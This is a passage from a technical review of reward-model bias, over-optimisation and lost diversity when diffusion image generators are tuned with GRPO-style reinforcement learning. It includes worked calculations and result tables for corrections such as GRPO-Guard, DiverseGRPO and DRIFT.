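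They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the fit gives β₀ = −2, and an attractive face (A = 0.9) scores 0.6 points higher than a plainer one (A = 0.4). The correction subtracts 1.8 from the first score and 0.8 from the second, so the plainer face now scores 0.4 points higher.

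The correction reduced the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The group fitted the correction on 1,000 images and tested it on 9,000 others. Across four preference models and five image generators, the largest remaining correlation was 0.11.

However, the correction was tested only on the scores of finished images and was never used to train a generator. Training would be a harder test, because the generator changes in response to the reward. A correction fitted to its old images might not suit the new ones, and the generator could learn to produce images that the attractiveness network scores wrongly.

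A different correction has been through that test. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with HPSv2.1's taste for smooth, glossy images. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture. HPSv2.1 compares an image's vector with the prompt's vector e, so they looked for a direction b that would shift the prompt in a similar way without relying on a particular word:

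corrected prompt = e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋)

Here e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, each rescaled to length 1, and ω is greater than 1. The method first learns b with the image generator frozen, then freezes b and trains the generator on the corrected score.

The paper reports that the corrected reward led to more varied pictures and better human ratings than the uncorrected one. Its test set has 3,200 prompts that name identities, styles, layouts and tones, so it checks whether the model can still vary its pictures on request. The experiment shows that a corrected reward can remain effective during training, but gloss is a different problem from attractiveness.

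### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

A reward for general appeal can also work against a user who wants something unappealing. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single aesthetic score represents an imaginary average person and imposes that person's taste on everyone. The paper focuses on deliberately blurred, clashing, surreal or sad images, which artists have long used for satire and protest. It argues that a tool that keeps beautifying such images also teaches its users to prefer the beautified versions.

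HPSv3's training data shows how filtering removes unusual tastes. Annotators first had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and the training set kept only image pairs on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. This makes the labels cleaner, but it discards the pairs on which tastes differ.

To test the effect, Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary captions and used a language model to rewrite them to include features that annotators usually mark down, such as poor lighting. Image generators produced one picture from each version. The researchers then tested whether reward models could pick the picture that better fitted the rewritten prompt, using a large vision-language model's answers as the reference. Those answers agreed well with human judgments (a kappa of 0.80).

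A second test used happy faces that an image editor had made angry, fearful or sad. The prompt named the negative emotion, and the reward model had to score the matching face higher. BLIP, in the first row, had no preference training.

| Model | Rewritten prompts | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 97% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

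On the rewritten prompts, CLIP scored 91% and PickScore 85%, so the prompts were not too hard for models of this kind to understand. The accuracy figures overstate how well some models follow prompts, because the published statistics imply that the deliberately unappealing picture was the right answer in nearly every pair. A program that always chose it would have scored close to 100%. The test most clearly shows how often each model picks the more appealing picture over the one that matches the prompt.

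HPSv3 also gave low scores to established art. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have put them tenth of twelve on its leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while generated images in a popular style often score between 10 and 15. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* (2026) makes a related argument from art history, noting that Impressionism and Cubism were also rejected at first.

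The effect varied more among image generators. In about 64% of cases, a version of FLUX tuned with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP produced a picture for the rewritten prompt that fitted that prompt no better than its picture for the ordinary one. It could draw happy faces but usually failed at angry, fearful and sad ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore followed the rewritten prompts about as often as the untuned model did.

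The best defence of optimising for preference is that most people who type a short prompt want an attractive picture, so a model trained to suit majority taste is a sensible product. Some of the requested features, such as blur, also look like technical faults. Guo and colleagues answer that blur can be a deliberate choice, and that most of the other features they tested are matters of style. They accept general taste as a default, provided that an explicit request can override it.

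That concession removes much of the disagreement. The reply defends a default style for prompts that don't specify one, while the experiments tested prompts that do. Google's Nano Banana produced both conventional and deliberately unattractive pictures well, so developers don't have to give up one to get the other. It is unclear how often the problem affects ordinary users, because few of them write prompts like those in the test.

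### When clipping fails

Biased scores affect training from the first update. Over-optimisation develops later and comes partly from the training algorithm. ReFL's noisy, high-scoring images were an early example, and GRPO-type methods have their own form of over-optimisation.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that clipping hardly restrained Flow-GRPO's updates towards high-scoring images. The ratio of a step's new probability to its old one was nearly always below 1, so it never reached the upper clipping limit.

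A short calculation shows why. Suppose an update moves the mean of every number in the compressed image by d standard deviations, in a direction unrelated to the fresh noise z in a particular sample. Each number then contributes

log w = d · z − d²/2

The random part averages out, but the second term is always negative. With d = 0.1, the average is −0.005. The software averages over all the numbers in the image, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 has 65,536 of them at 512 pixels, so the random part of the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1 / 256 ≈ 0.0004. The ratio is therefore about 0.995 nearly every time, too low to reach an upper limit of 1.0001.

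The lower limit still works, which makes the problem worse. When a bad image's ratio falls below that limit, clipping removes its gradient and the model stops learning from it, while good images keep their full influence. The model keeps raising the probability of whatever scores well, including images the reward model overrates.

GRPO-Guard adds the missing amount back before clipping. If s is the standard deviation of the noise at a given step and Δμ is the change in the mean, the corrected value is

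s · (log w + ‖Δμ‖² / 2s²)

Multiplying by s makes the spread similar across steps, so one clip range can suit all of them. The method also rebalances the gradients, whose size had varied about twentyfold between steps.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained without a KL penalty. The last column averages three quality scores that were not training rewards, with the untuned model set to 1.

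| Training reward | Method | Score on that reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| GenEval | GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Lettering | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Lettering | GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.1 | 1.16 |
| PickScore | GRPO-Guard | 23.3 | 1.20 |

The correction prevented nearly all the loss of quality with the lettering reward and about a third of it with GenEval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't remove flaws in the reward model.

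In the PickScore rows, Flow-GRPO's average quality score rose to 1.16, even though it drew nearly identical faces from different starting noises and bodies with distorted proportions. The three quality scores come from reward models that score one image at a time, so they can't detect repetition across images, and here they evidently missed the distortion too.

*λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) develops the correction further. It derives the downward shift and the spread of the ratio from one quantity, which measures how far the update has moved the model relative to the noise at that step. In a small test model, this derivation predicted an average log w of −0.0027 at the last step, exactly the measured value. The method calculates the quantity during training and reduces the updates at any step where it exceeds a set budget. It scored higher than the best earlier correction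 on lettering and human-preference rewards.

Over-optimisation isn't inevitable, even without these changes. *ExploreNet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval 2 using ordinary Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. The GenEval 2 score rose from 0.24 to 0.50, while the HPSv2.1 and aesthetic scores hardly changed and ImageReward rose from 0.93 to 1.11. Combining a penalty with a reward that checks many details of the prompt may leave fewer easy ways to exploit the reward. However, none of these scores measures variety.

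### Why even a fair reward reduces variety

Suppose that a model can draw three pictures for a prompt, each with a probability of one third, and that a perfectly fair reward gives them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. All three are good. The formula used earlier for gender shares gives the best model's probabilities under a KL penalty of strength β:

| Penalty strength β | Picture scoring 1.0 | Picture scoring 0.9 | Picture scoring 0.8 |
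|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.01 | More than 99.99% | Less than 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

As β approaches zero, the best model draws only the highest-scoring picture. A distribution with all its probability at one point is called a Dirac delta, hence the title of *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The narrowing in this example comes from the objective, which has no term that favours drawing a second good picture, and not from a fault in the reward.

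Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how a model gets there during training. They group a prompt's possible images into types, such as front views and side views. If type k has share wₖ and average reward rₖ, its share changes at the rate

dwₖ/dt = wₖ · (rₖ − average reward)

Biologists use the same equation for competing species. If two types start at 50% each, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the ratio of the better type's share to the other's grows as exp(0.1t). The better type has 73% at t = 10, 95% at t = 30 and over 99% at t = 50. A smaller gap in reward would delay this outcome but not prevent it.

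A KL penalty slows the narrowing, but the usual reverse form does little to bring back a type of image that has disappeared, like the lost drawings in the DDRL example. The penalty is also weakest in the early denoising steps, where most of the variety between images arises. In the *DiverseGRPO* experiments, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of that variety, because those steps settle the overall composition. The penalty is weak there because it is divided by the variance of the noise, which is highest in those steps. In the DPOK example, the change that gave a penalty of 0.005 would give only 0.0002 if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

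### Measuring and restoring variety

Most studies measure diversity with DreamSim, a network that predicts how similar two pictures look to people. They generate several images per prompt and average the DreamSim distance between pairs. The Vendi score instead estimates the number of effectively distinct images in a set, and recall estimates how much of the base model's range the tuned model still covers.

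DiverseGRPO adds a bonus for rare types of image. It uses DreamSim distances to sort the images for a prompt into clusters, and each image in a cluster of n out of N images earns

√(N / n)

DiverseGRPO gives larger rewards to images from smaller clusters. In a group of 24, an image from a cluster of 18 earns 1.15 and one from a cluster of 6 earns 2. Fair-GRPO also rewards rarity but needs named classes such as gender, while DiverseGRPO finds the clusters itself. DiverseGRPO also replaces the KL penalty with the squared difference between the two models' means, without dividing by the noise. It applies this penalty only to the first four steps, so later steps can improve the details freely.

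DiverseGRPO scored 18.8% higher on DreamSim diversity than Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward. The gain was about 14% on FLUX.1-dev, and also about 14% when HPSv3 was the reward. Image quality was the same or slightly better.

DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, makes three changes. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a closely related half, leaving out images with extreme rewards. It adds noise to the encoded prompt, mostly in the early steps. It also gives each image a bonus for differing from the others in its group, with a cap that limits the reward for strange or broken images.

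The paper includes a theorem that the diversity bonus leaves the best possible policy unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, in which the bonuses over all the steps add up to the diversity of the finished image. With the bonus added, an unusual image can end up with a higher total than a more typical one that scored slightly better, as a diversity bonus should allow.

The table compares methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with PickScore (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) as the reward:

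| Training | PickScore, rescaled | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.647 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.08 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.86 | 0.440 | 42.6 | 0.13 |
| GARDO | 0.85 | 0.444 | 43.1 | 0.14 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.17 |

Ordinary GRPO lost 0.271 of the original DreamSim diversity, and DRIFT avoided about a third of that loss. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it avoided about half. DRIFT used DreamSim in training, but the other two measures show the same pattern. The loss was greatest on recall, where even the best method covered only 17% of the base model's range. Some of the lost range would have been poor pictures, so full recall isn't the right goal.

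DRIFT's way of choosing images conflicts with other work. *Expand and Prune* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the images with the most widely spread rewards, because the model learns little from images with rewards close to the average. Its method reached a PickScore of 24.0, compared with 23.3 for Flow-GRPO, and trained 1.26 times as fast. In the *ExploreNet* experiments, groups with widely spread rewards also gave the fastest learning. But in DRIFT's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on similar images gave higher rewards and more variety than training on a widely spread subset. The studies used different models and selection rules, so it is still unclear which choice is best.

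A diversity bonus also does not correct the reward model's bias. DRIFT could produce a set of faces that differ in pose, hair and background but are all young and attractive, because PickScore still ranks them. Correcting PickScore for attractiveness would not keep the faces varied, since some face would still score highest and training would converge on it. Repairing the clipping helps with neither problem, although it can keep the pictures from deteriorating while a developer works on both.
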